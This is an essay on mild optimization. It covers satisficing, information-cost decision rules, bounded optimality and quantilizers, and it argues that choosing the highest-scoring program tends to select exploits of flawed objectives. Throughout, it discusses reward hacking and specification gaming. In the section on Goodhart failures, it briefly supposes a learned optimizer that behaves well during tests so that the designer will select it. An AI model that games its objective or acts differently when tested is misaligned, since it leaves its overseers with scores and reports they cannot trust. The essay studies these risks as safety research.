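*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) asks how little thinking can be optimal for people, who often seem to base a decision on only one or a few imagined possibilities. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine how the traffic could be today and take the route that would be faster in that case. Each imagined possibility is a sample from her beliefs. With several samples, she takes the route that is faster in most of them.

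The first sample helps far more than later ones. Suppose that one option is right with probability p, and that every value of p is equally likely. A guess without samples is right half the time. One sample raises this to 67% and three samples to 70%, while knowing p exactly would raise it to 75%.

Samples also take time. Vul and colleagues imagine someone who has 100 seconds and earns a dollar for each correct choice. Acting takes her one second, and so does drawing a sample. If she guesses, she makes 100 choices and earns about $50. If she draws one sample per choice, she has time for only 50 choices, and at 67% accuracy she earns about $33. If she also loses a dollar for each wrong choice, guessing earns nothing on average, and one sample per choice is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. The answer is nearly the same if she can stop sampling as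 soon as the evidence is strong enough.

This optimal behaviour looks lazy, but only within each decision, because the decision-maker stops early so that she can make more decisions. Likewise, if a painting robot's score counted the cars it painted, the best program would skip the second coat and start on the next car at once. It would meet the first requirement, because it would stop improving each result once that result was good enough, but it would never stop producing results.

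### A price on information

In the models so far, an agent with a given cost of thinking follows a definite stopping rule. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, instead model costly thinking as a change in probabilities. The agent begins with a distribution p₀, the probability of each choice before it has thought about the problem. Thinking changes p₀ into a distribution p that favours better options, and the further p is from p₀, the greater the cost.

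The cost of thinking follows from a few assumptions. Bringing about a less probable outcome must have a higher cost, and narrowing the options in two stages must have the same total cost as doing it in one. The cost must therefore be logarithmic. Settling with certainty on an option of initial probability p₀(x) has a cost of −(1/β) log p₀(x), where β is a resource parameter that is large when thinking takes few resources. For an option that the agent would initially have picked once in a hundred times, the cost is 4.6/β.

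The agent then maximizes expected utility minus the cost of information,

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)],

and the best distribution is

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x′)e^(βU(x′)).

This softened choice rule makes the agent more likely to choose options with higher utility, but not certain to choose the best one. When β is close to 0, the agent hardly departs from its initial habits. As β grows without limit, the rule approaches ordinary maximization.

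The softened rule is closely related to satisficing. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) note in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that sampling methods can follow it exactly without an exhaustive search. One such method draws an option from p₀ and accepts it with probability e^(−β(U* − U(x))), where U* is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it draws another. This amounts to accepting the first option whose utility passes a random threshold, which lies 1/β below U* on average. With the tickets and β = 5, the average threshold is 0.8, the same as the ticket buyer's at a price of 0.02.

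The results for the exploit are much the same as before. With one exploit per hundred tickets and β = 5, the softened rule selects it about 5% of the time. The formula depends on utility only through the product βU, so multiplying the payoffs by 100 has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. Either change raises the exploit's chance of selection to about 83%.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes an agent whose planning is interrupted. To an outside observer, the agent appears to be trading utility against information costs, but it cannot reason about those costs itself. This is an important difference from bounded optimality, and the paper considers it a fundamental difference from Russell's work on metareasoning. The agent's restraint therefore doesn't come from deciding that more thought would be wasteful, though it still depends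 on how much thinking the agent can do.

### Satisficing as a means and as an end

In each of these models, the agent accepts a good-enough option as a way to get the best overall result. We can call this instrumental satisficing. Good's type II rationality has the same aim, and even Simon, whom Russell and Subramanian quote, described a global problem of finding the best decision "net of computational costs". A genuine satisficer, by contrast, accepts an option because it is good enough, and would do so even if finding a better one took no effort.

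If only behaviour matters, instrumental satisficing often counts as mild optimization, because an agent that stops after five tickets does the same thing whatever its reasons. Considering the time and energy that thinking takes is also a sensible part of rationality. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad makes the point with a trip from Oxford to London. Walking there may be irrational even for someone able to do it, because it takes time and energy, and a long calculation can be irrational for the same reason.

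Some researchers have long objected to treating this as bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon introduced the term to argue against neoclassical economics and its assumption of perfect rationality. The economist George Stigler then modelled limited search as optimization, in which a car buyer visits dealers until another visit would cost more than it is likely to save. Simon complained that this turned the theory of search back into utility maximization. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies simple decision rules, also denies that optimization under constraints is bounded rationality. To find the optimal stopping point, an agent has to estimate the value of further search and of everything else it could do with its time. That can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem.

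This objection is strong against an agent that works out its own stopping point, but weaker against a bounded-optimal one, because the designer can do the calculation beforehand and give the program only the result. A ticket-buying program needs to store only one number, 0.8, and compare each ticket with it. The designer still finds that number by maximizing, so the objection remains relevant to whether the program's restraint is mildness or a by-product of the search for a high score.

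### If thinking were free

One way to distinguish the two kinds of satisficing is to remove the penalty for computation and see whether the restraint remains. In the models above, the restraint disappears. The ticket buyer's threshold rises to 1, and if some tickets are exploits, she keeps buying until she has a ticket with the top score, which is almost certainly an exploit. Without a time penalty, Russell and Subramanian's aspiration level is the quality of the best rule available. Vul and colleagues say that a decision-maker who faces no penalty for sampling should take infinitely many samples. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier statement of the information-cost theory, recovers ordinary expected-utility maximization when resource costs are negligible.

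A defender of the instrumental view can reply that computation is never free. Ortega and Braun base their theory on the fact that every decision-maker is a physical system and needs resources to change its state. But the argument against instrumental satisficing doesn't require computation to be free. In the ticket model, the exploit's share rose from 5% to 45% when the resources used for computation counted for a hundred times less relative to the task's importance. Faster hardware can reduce this relative weight, and so can a more important task. Thorstad accepts a similar point about people, that being able to think longer and harder can make it rational to do so.

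Some restraint would remain even if computation were free and unlimited. Thorstad gives three reasons why simple rules of thumb are often rational: they save effort, people may be unable to carry out anything more complex, and simple rules sometimes give better answers. Only the third would still apply, because a complex rule can fit a small set of examples too closely however much computation is available. A bounded-optimal program might therefore stay simple on any machine, if simplicity raised its average score. This protects against errors in the program's estimate of the score, but not against errors in the score itself. If the mail sorter's objective leaves out torn letters, the fact that a simple rule avoids overfitting is no reason to expect it to tear fewer of them than a complex one.

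A genuine satisficer passes the test. Suppose a designer fixes the ticket threshold at 0.8, regardless of the price and the stakes. The agent buys about five tickets and ends up with the exploit about 5% of the time, even if tickets are free. In the middle case of the table, its average score is 0.90, compared with 0.988 for the optimal agent, so anyone ranking the two programs by score would choose the optimal agent. But the satisficer's average value to the designer is higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.54.

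## The argument that full optimization returns when the program is chosen

The ticket buyer has to search while she plays, drawing tickets at random and paying 0.02 for each, so she stops early and seldom ends up with an exploit. Now suppose the tickets hang on a rack in a fixed order, and a designer looks up every score before writing the buyer's instructions. An exploit scores 1 and every honest ticket scores less, so the best instruction is to buy the ticket in a particular slot that holds an exploit. The buyer then buys a single ticket for a net score of 0.98, compared with 0.81 under the best stopping rule, and her chance of ending up with an exploit rises from 5% to 100%. She hardly has to think, because the designer has already searched the rack without paying for any tickets.

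The definition of bounded optimality allows the same thing, because it takes a maximum over programs and contains no term for the work of finding that maximum.

### The premises and an example

The argument has four premises:

1. A bounded-optimal program has the highest average score on the stated objective among all programs that the machine M can run.
2. The stated objective differs somewhere from what the designer wants.
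3. If some program that M can run exploits the difference and scores higher than every honest program, the bounded-optimal program is an exploiting one.
4. An exploit can be costly to find and cheap to run, so limits at run time do not necessarily exclude it.

On this argument, a bounded agent's program can contain the results of an unbounded search. Russell and Subramanian don't make the argument, but it requires only their definition of bounded optimality and the assumption that the objective is flawed.

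Their three decision rules can serve as the honest programs, whose scores equal their real worth to the designer. As before, r1 scores 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 scores 0.5 and takes 5, and r3 scores 0.7 and takes 7. We can add an exploit that scores 0.9 but is worth −1 to the designer. With a known deadline, the best program is the highest-scoring one that finishes in time, so whether the exploit is chosen depends on how long it takes to run.

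| Deadline | Best program if the exploit takes 3 s | Real worth | Best program if the exploit takes 9 s | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | r1 | 0.2 | r1 | 0.2 |
| 4 s | exploit | −1 | r1 | 0.2 |
| 6 s | exploit | −1 | r2 | 0.5 |
| 8 s | exploit | −1 | r3 | 0.7 |
| 10 s | exploit | −1 | exploit | −1 |

A 3-second exploit wins at every deadline of 3 seconds or more. If the exploit takes 9 seconds, a 6-second deadline excludes it and selects r2, but this protection depends on the speed of the machine. On a machine 1.2 times faster, r3 finishes in 5.8 seconds, and both the score and the real worth rise to 0.7. On a machine 1.5 times faster, the exploit finishes in exactly 6 seconds. A designer who watches only the score would see a second improvement, because the score rises to 0.9 even though the real worth falls to −1.

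Penalizing time instead of setting a deadline doesn't help much here. At a penalty of 0.05 per second, the 9-second exploit has a net score of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for r3. The exploit loses only if the penalty is above 0.1 per second, and the best program is then r1, the weakest of the honest rules.

The first premise is true by definition, but it covers every program M can run, and designers often choose from a much smaller set. The mail sorter's program, for example, was the best only among sequences of 40 networks. If none of those sequences is an exploit, the best of them is honest. This protection comes from the designer's restriction, not the machine.

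### Flaws in the objective and in the model of the world

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the second premise always holds for general-purpose AI. A learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical objective, while people's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't solve this, because the learned objective has its own errors. The case is weaker for narrow tasks such as chess, which has exact rules for who has won. But even there, the designer wants wins by legal play, and a score that counts only recorded wins doesn't check whether the play was legal.

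Some differences between a stated objective and the true one are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two objectives "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, much like an agent function.) In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the stated objective rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. But if it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

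A resource limit can turn this flaw into a loss for the owner. A robot with time for the whole house can clean all three rooms and still get the full score. But if its battery only lasts long enough to clean either the attic or the other two rooms, the best-scoring program cleans the attic, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

Skalse and colleagues call an imperfect objective hackable if it reverses the true objective's ranking of some pair of policies. They prove that when the policies include all stochastic ones, this always happens unless the two objectives rank every policy alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, so it also affects a rule that accepts any such policy. But for a finite set of policies, they prove that every true objective has an imperfect but informative substitute that never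 reverses its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected a small oversight in this theorem by excluding a degenerate case.

Because M can run only finitely many programs, the finite result suggests that some imperfect objective would be safe to maximize on M. But the theorem doesn't identify that objective, and a designer who can't write down the true objective can't check whether the stated one qualifies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimization, unless designers give up optimizing rewards altogether. A fixed machine limits the set of policies, but bounded optimality still optimizes as far as possible within that set.

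A perfect objective would not be enough either, because a program's value V(l, M, E) also depends on the environment E, which the designer usually has to model. If a simulated sorting office has belts that never jam, the best program in the simulation may run them fast enough to jam real ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. The paper shows that the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect objective for a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe imperfect model. It also proves that for every reversal caused by a wrong model, some wrong objective would cause the same reversal in the real environment. The rest of the argument can therefore treat both kinds of error as flaws in the objective.

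### When cheating scores higher than honest work

The third premise is close to a truth of logic, because if an exploit scores higher than every honest program, the highest-scoring program isn't honest. But such an exploit may not exist, and hackability alone doesn't show that one does. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

Suppose the 3-second exploit scores 0.4 instead of 0.9. It still beats r1 at a deadline of 4 seconds, but it loses to r2 at 6 seconds. Here a faster machine makes the agent safer, because a machine 1.25 times faster can finish r2 in exactly 4 seconds. More computing power favours exploits only where an exploit can outscore the best honest program. If honest programs can reach an objective's maximum score, an exploit can at best tie with them, though the definition does not determine which of the tied programs the agent will run.

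An exploit also doesn't have to work every time. Suppose the original exploit, which scores 0.9, is available in one episode out of ten, and a program can check for it in half a second. A program that uses the exploit when it can and otherwise runs r2 finishes within 6 seconds. Its average score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, so it beats r2, but its real worth is only 0.35. Russell and Subramanian's simple sequences of rules can't branch like this, but their general definition covers any program that fits the machine. Someone who watched this program for ten episodes would have a 35% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

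### Costly to find, cheap to run

Suppose that the 3-second exploit is one of 1,000 possible action sequences and can be found only by trying them. An agent that searched for it at run time might need 50 minutes, far more than any deadline in the table, while a program that already contains the sequence needs 3 seconds. The glitches in Taylor and colleagues' proposed test games are similar, since a player needs ingenuity only to discover the right sequence of moves, not to repeat it.

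Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme case. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, and many security systems rely on nobody being able to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same output. SHA-512 has 512-bit outputs, so finding a collision by trying inputs would take about 2^256 attempts. But collisions certainly exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. *A footnote on collision-resistance* points out that there must therefore also be a short program that prints a collision, with both inputs written into its code, though nobody knows what that program is. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) states more generally that an efficient collision-finding program always exists, even if no human can write it down.

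If a designer scored programs by whether they print a SHA-512 collision, a slow computer with a little memory could run the best one, so the computer's speed would make almost no difference.

Cryptographers often call a system secure if no attack program that is likely to succeed runs in less than a certain time, typically 2^128 steps. This definition ignores the computation needed to prepare the program. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, give strong evidence that considerably faster attack programs exist for four widely used systems, including the cipher AES-128, if that computation is not counted. Bounded optimality also ignores preparation, because V(l, M, E) depends on what a program does on M and not on the work that went into choosing it.

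Russell and Subramanian's own method relies on preparation that isn't counted against the agent's running time. For a general distribution of deadlines, they find the best sequence of rules by filling in a table with a row for each rule and a column for each possible finishing time. With 40 networks that take from 1 to 40 units of time, the table has 32,800 entries and takes at most about 1.3 million comparisons to fill. The designer fills it before the first letter arrives, so this doesn't slow the sorter down. The learning algorithm they analyse for improving the rules also runs outside the agent.

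A limited machine does offer some protection against stored exploits, and cryptographers use a similar idea. They usually define collision resistance for a large family of hash functions. A random key selects one function after the attacker has fixed a program, so a stored collision for one function is useless against almost all the others. With a 128-bit key there could be 2^128 functions, and a computer with 2^26 bits of memory can't store a collision for each. An agent designer could likewise vary details of the environment so that no memorized sequence works twice.

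Varying the details does less against exploits that follow a general method. Running the belt too fast tears letters in every batch, whatever is written on them. Preparation can also help with cases nobody has seen yet. For example, someone can prepare the faster attacks on AES-128 long before the cipher's user chooses a secret key.

### Four ways for a score to mislead

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways this happens. Choosing among programs can cause all four, though not on every machine.

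*Regressional* failure can occur in any selection by a score that is an imperfect guide to worth, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. Suppose the real worth of programs and the errors in their scores follow independent bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winner's lead in score over a typical program is error. A designer who knows this can discount the winner's score in advance, and the winner is still better than average, so the result is disappointing but not dangerous.

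*Causal* failure occurs when raising the score doesn't raise the quantity it was correlated with. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. A manager of the mail sorter might notice that it rejects few letters on days when it sorts accurately, because clear handwriting leads to both. If she then scores programs by how few letters they reject, the highest-scoring program sends every illegible letter to some bin, which even a very small machine can do.

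*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches options unlike those for which the score was a good guide. The exploit in the running example is an extremal failure. Score and worth agree exactly for r1, r2 and r3, so a designer who had tested only those three would have no reason to suspect a problem. But maximizing over everything M can run means considering the strangest programs as well as the familiar ones. M's size and speed determine which strange programs it can run and therefore, in the example, whether the failure occurs.

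*Adversarial* failure requires another agent that manipulates the score. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain such agents. For example, a learned optimizer, which is a program that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, might behave well during tests so that the designer will select it. None of the three honest rules could do this, and a small machine may have no room for a program that could.

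Exact bounded optimality gives some protection against this kind of deception, because the score in the definition covers everything the program does, including what it does after the tests. If a program's later behaviour lowers its score on the stated objective, an otherwise identical program without that behaviour ranks above it. This doesn't protect against harm that the objective leaves out, or help a designer who can see only test results. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should always print 1, some of which print 0 after a very long time. To be sure of a program, a tester would need to see a number of correct outputs that grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. Finite memory limits the wait, but on an 8-megabyte computer the limit is around 2^(2^26) steps.

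According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four failures tend to appear roughly in the order given here as optimization becomes stronger. A designer who has corrected regressional errors therefore can't assume that a stronger search will be safe.

### A standard that nobody has to search for

A defender of bounded-optimal agents can object that bounded optimality is a standard a program can meet however it was produced, much as a road may be the shortest route between two towns even if nobody has compared it with the others. Mild optimization is about how hard something optimizes. If a program could be bounded-optimal without anyone having searched for it, the definition alone can't show that it is the product of strong optimization. For example, the program that prints a SHA-512 collision would get the top score, but no search has found it.

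The objection is correct about the definition, but a designer who wants a bounded-optimal agent can get the program only by selection or luck. Even a small computer can run so many programs that a random choice has practically no chance of being the best, unless a large share of them tie for first place. Deriving the program mathematically is also a form of selection, because it involves comparing the available programs and keeping the best.

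A bounded-optimal program found by luck would also be no safer than one found by search. With a 6-second deadline and a 3-second exploit, the exploit is bounded-optimal and r2 isn't, however the designer came by them. If she writes r2 because it is the sensible way to do the job, and a typing error turns it into the exploit, she has a bounded-optimal program that nobody searched for, and it is worth −1.

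### The search that designers really run

The defender's better reply is that real designers almost never reach the maximum. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) examine software that searches for good learning programs. Most such tools repeatedly propose a candidate, train it on part of the data and test it on the rest, usually under a time limit. Hüllermeier and colleagues' impression is that existing tools do not manage their own limited resources in a provably optimal way.

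*Take Goodhart Seriously* divides the shortfall of a trained model into three errors. *Approximation error* arises because the model can't represent the ideal function, *estimation error* because the training data are only a sample, and *optimization error* because training ends before it finds the best settings. A bounded-optimal program has something like approximation error, since it is only the best program that M can run. Estimation and optimization error make real programs fall short of bounded-optimal ones.

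If real programs fall short in this way, how strongly flaws in the objective are exploited depends on the search the designer ran, not on the theoretical maximum. Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 exploits a flaw and outscores every program that doesn't. A designer who tests 100 random candidates has about a 1% chance of choosing an exploit, and one who tests 10,000 has a 63% chance. Rogaway deals with a similar gap in cryptography, between programs that exist and programs people can write down, by stating theorems about explicitly given procedures.

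This reply narrows the conclusion considerably. An agent whose designer searched only a little may be fairly mild, and many real agents may be like this. But such an agent isn't bounded-optimal, and its mildness comes from falling short of that standard. The reply also doesn't apply when the set of programs is small and well understood, as with the 40 networks, because a designer can then find the exact maximum on an ordinary computer.

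Accepting a score below the best does not rule out the exploit either. With an 8-second deadline and the 3-second exploit, a designer who accepts any score within 0.2 of the best may end up with r3 or with the exploit. Skalse and colleagues define hackability without assuming that training finds an optimum, only that it tends to move towards higher scores. They do so partly because the results of training are hard to predict and scores can improve suddenly.

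*Take Goodhart Seriously* proposes limiting optimization pressure by either stopping the optimization early, with a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. Using a slow machine is similar to the second method. In the running example, the slow machine works if the exploit takes 9 seconds but fails if it takes 3, and a designer who doesn't know about the exploit can't tell which is the case.

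## How much selection a machine limit removes

Relying on a slow machine could still make sense if a smaller or slower machine always meant a weaker search for high scores. A mild optimizer needs a search whose strength can be adjusted, and hardware is easy to adjust. Whether machine size can be used to set that strength depends on how much selection a given size allows and how much is safe.

### Selection in bits

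If a share s of all options score at least as well as the chosen one, the choice took log2(1/s) bits of selection, so each extra bit halves the share. The best of N randomly drawn programs is typically in about the top 1/N, so choosing it takes about log2 N bits, or 6.6 bits for 100 programs, 13.3 for 10,000 and 20 for a million. Language model developers use this procedure, called best-of-N sampling, to choose among a model's answers.

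The 8-megabyte chess computer that Russell and Subramanian describe can hold any one of up to 2^(2^26) programs. If exactly one of them is best, picking it takes 2^26 bits of selection, or about 67 million. A designer who had tested a billion random programs every second since the Big Bang and kept the best one would have applied about 88 bits.

The 67 million bits are a ceiling. If the best program takes up 1 kilobyte and ignores the rest of the memory, every way of filling the rest gives an equally good program, and picking one of them takes at most 8,192 bits. Limiting memory is therefore a poor control, because an exploit that fits in 1 kilobyte remains available when the designer cuts the memory from 8 megabytes to 1 kilobyte, even though the ceiling falls by a factor of more than 8,000.

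To limit selection to 20 bits through memory alone, the designer would have to limit programs to two and a half bytes, which is too small for any useful program in ordinary machine code. The amount of selection can be small if the designer chooses from ready-made parts. Choosing one of the mail sorter's 40 networks takes 5.3 bits, and choosing any set of them to run in order of quality takes at most 40 bits. In a real sorter, however, someone would have had to train the networks, and these figures leave out the selection involved in that.

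Halving the processor's speed doesn't change how many programs the machine can hold, so the ceiling stays at 67 million bits. It does change how well each program scores, and the new best program may be more or less honest than the old one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that sets the amount of selection directly. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under behaviour the designer trusts, such as that of people doing the same job. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI built to cure cancer. The AI could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A maximizer might do that, but people hardly ever would, so a quantilizer based on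 human behaviour is unlikely to.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. The quantilizer takes each action above the cut-off with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q,

gives whatever probability is left to the action at the cut-off, and never takes an action below it. The action at the cut-off also gets at most D(a)/q, because it and the actions above it have a combined base probability of at least q. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

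Taylor's bound follows in one line. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that an action does and the stated objective misses. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a),

so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that the trusted behaviour does little harm on average.

For example, suppose human operators run the mail sorter's belt slowly 50% of the time, at medium speed 30%, fast 15% and very fast 5%, and the score rises with speed. Only the very fast setting tears letters, doing 10 units of damage, so the operators' expected damage is 0.5. A 10% quantilizer chooses "very fast" half the time and "fast" the other half, so its expected damage is 5, ten times the operators'. A 50% quantilizer chooses "very fast" 10% of the time, so its expected damage is 1. A maximizer always chooses "very fast" and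 does 10 units of damage.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better with the same guarantee. Suppose a designer knows only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k and wants to cap the rule's expected cost at k/q whatever the cost function is. All of the cost might fall on a single action a, which would then cost k/D(a). Since this could be any action, the rule must give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within these limits by giving the best actions their maximum probability first. If a rule ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, its expected cost has no cap, since that action's cost could be anything.

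A quantilizer with q = 2^−n applies n bits of selection. The table shows how different settings affect the chance of a disaster that would happen once in a million decisions under the base distribution. The third column assumes the simplest implementation, which draws about 1/q actions from the base distribution and keeps the best.

| q | Bits of selection | Draws per decision | Cap on the risk of disaster |
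|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2^−20 | 20 | about a million | none |

At 20 bits the cap is slightly above 1, so it rules out nothing. The designer's total margin is log2(1/base risk), which is only a few dozen bits even for a very safe base distribution.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) applies similar reasoning to the obvious base distribution, a model trained to imitate people. Drawing more samples from it finds more capable plans, but people are less likely to produce those plans, so power and danger rise together. The sampling work grows as 1/q while the bits of selection grow only as log(1/q), and Jermyn suspects that training a bigger model would be a more efficient way to gain capability. A reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate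 people, not safer than the imitation itself.

### Where the guarantee fails

The bound requires the hidden part of the objective to contain only costs, or at least no large benefits. Suppose the operators run the belt slowly on half of all days and quickly on the other half. Slow days protect fragile letters and are worth 1 more than their score, while fast days are worth 1 less, so the operators' hidden cost averages zero. A 50% quantilizer that ranks actions by speed always runs the belt quickly and has a hidden cost of 1 every day. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

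Carey also tested quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing three games with flawed rewards. One game rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained only to maximize the stated reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. But quantilizing clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 1%. In the pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. They had learned from a few hundred recorded games and only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

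Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires six separate steps, and a human operator takes each one time in ten, independently of the others. The operator then completes the whole sequence once in a million attempts. If all six steps raise the score, a 10% quantilizer that treats each step as a new decision takes every one of them with certainty, because its 3.3 bits of selection per step add up to 20 bits over the sequence. A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences would keep the risk to at most 1 in 100,000, but it would have to choose complete plans instead of single steps.

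### Optimizers with short answers

Limiting an optimizer's output can have much the same effect as using a quantilizer. An optimizer of unlimited power that has to describe its chosen strategy in n bits performs about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n. This argument comes from a 2021 post, listed on the *Quantilization* index page of the discussion forum LessWrong, that equated quantilizers with optimizers with bounded output.

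One half of the proof shows that the quantilizer does at least as well. Suppose the base distribution generates strategies by reading random bits as descriptions. The best strategy with an n-bit description then has probability at least 2^−(n+c), where c is a constant that depends on the description language. A quantilizer that picks from the top 2^−(n+c) of the base distribution must choose that strategy or one that scores at least as high.

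The other half starts from a fixed list of strategies drawn from the base distribution by a pseudorandom generator. On average, one entry in 2^n is in the top 2^−n, so the first such entry probably appears within a few times 2^n places. For n = 10, the chance that none of the first 8,192 entries is in the top 1/1,024 is about 0.03%, and 13 bits can specify any of those positions. An optimizer with n bits plus a constant can therefore specify a strategy as good as the quantilizer's typical choice, and it may find a better one.

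Both halves assume a flexible language, in which a short description can be a program that works out a longer strategy. The environment can supply this flexibility instead, if the strategy "go to a computer and type in this program" is available. Also, no description must be the beginning of another, or the gap between the two agents may grow slowly with n.

The equivalence concerns performance, and whether the optimizer with short answers is equally safe depends on what its answers mean. Suppose it may choose only a 2-bit random seed for a program that imitates a human operator. It can pick the best of four imitations, and its expected harm is at most four times the operator's, because the chosen imitation can't do more harm than all four together. If the 2 bits instead select one of four arbitrary machines to switch on, the limit on output gives no such bound.

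### From short answers to short programs

In bounded optimality, the designer's search is the optimizer and the agent program is its output. A machine with n bits of memory limits that program to n bits. If the base distribution fills the memory uniformly at random, choosing a best program is exactly equivalent to quantilizing with q = 2^−n, because each filling has probability 2^−n and the top 2^−n of the distribution is a best program. The bounded-optimal chess program, which has 67,108,864 bits of memory, is therefore what a quantilizer with q = 2^−67,108,864 would choose. Taylor's bound applies to this program, but q is so small that the bound rules nothing out.

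The constant c makes it hard for a designer to imitate a quantilizer with q = 2^−20 over larger programs by cutting the program memory to 20 bits. The machine needs code to turn a 20-bit number into a full program, as well as time and working memory to run that code before the deadline. Theorists can ignore a constant when n is large, but c extra bits of selection multiply the cap on risk by 2^c, so ten extra bits make the cap about a thousand times weaker.

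A limit on the program also restrains the agent less than a limit on its output would. A program of a few thousand bits can act for years and respond to everything it perceives. It can also search. If it tries 2^40 sequences of moves and plays the best, it adds 40 bits of selection among them. The length of its code doesn't reflect this selection, but processor speed does limit it.

The bigger obstacle is the base distribution. Random programs do little harm on average because almost all of them do nothing useful, but the quantilizer's bound on expected harm becomes too loose to help long before the selection is strong enough to find a competent program. Suppose one random program in 2^50 sorts mail well, and a quarter of these get the highest scores by running the belt too fast. A quantilizer with q = 2^−50 picks a reckless program 25% of the time, and one with q = 2^−52 always does. If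 the base is instead human operators, of whom one in ten sorts well and one in a million is reckless, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is also competent, and its chance of picking a reckless operator is at most 1 in 100,000. Safety depends on the ratio of careful to reckless high scorers, and a smaller memory doesn't generally improve that ratio.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is more pessimistic about random selection. It argues that the danger lies in the kind of plan that can achieve something very hard, even if someone draws the plan at random, weighted by length, from all those that would work. A commenter objected that training a neural network isn't like drawing at random from all low-error networks, because training favours simple ones. Favouring simple networks changes the base distribution, but someone would still have to show that simple, high-scoring networks are mostly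 honest.

### Quantilizing over programs

A designer can quantilize over programs from a better source instead of choosing the highest-scoring program. Suppose a company's engineers write programs for a machine with an 8-second deadline. Of their programs, 20% are like r1 (score 0.2), 40% are like r2 (0.5), 39% are like r3 (0.7), and 1% contain the 3-second exploit, which scores 0.9 but is worth −1. The designer picks at random from the top-scoring share q.

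| q | Bits | Chance of the exploit | Average score | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 2.5% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100% | 0.90 | −1 |

A little selection helps because it removes weak programs faster than it favours the exploit. The real worth is highest at q = 40%, but the score keeps rising with further selection until only the exploit is left. A designer who tunes q to maximize the score therefore ends up with the bounded-optimal program.

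Random choice also gives less variety than it seems to if many programs share one exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states of the world. In a simple setting, where an agent can reach any state and stay there, it can choose at random among the states with an observed reward above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 6% of the reward it could have had, while a maximizer may lose nearly all of it. But the guarantee fails if the agent picks among high-scoring policies instead of states, because a single corrupt state may be easy to reach in many ways, and then most of the top policies get their reward from it. Similarly, a thousand mail-sorting programs may all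 run the belt at the same speed, even if they differ in everything else.

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose grouping policies by the states that supply their reward and choosing among the groups. They describe the resulting agent as unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every policy.

### Accepting the first program above a threshold

A designer could also draw the engineers' programs in random order and accept the first that scores at least 0.6. Two in five programs pass, so this amounts to quantilizing with q = 40%, and the designer accepts the exploit 2.5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.8, only the exploit passes.

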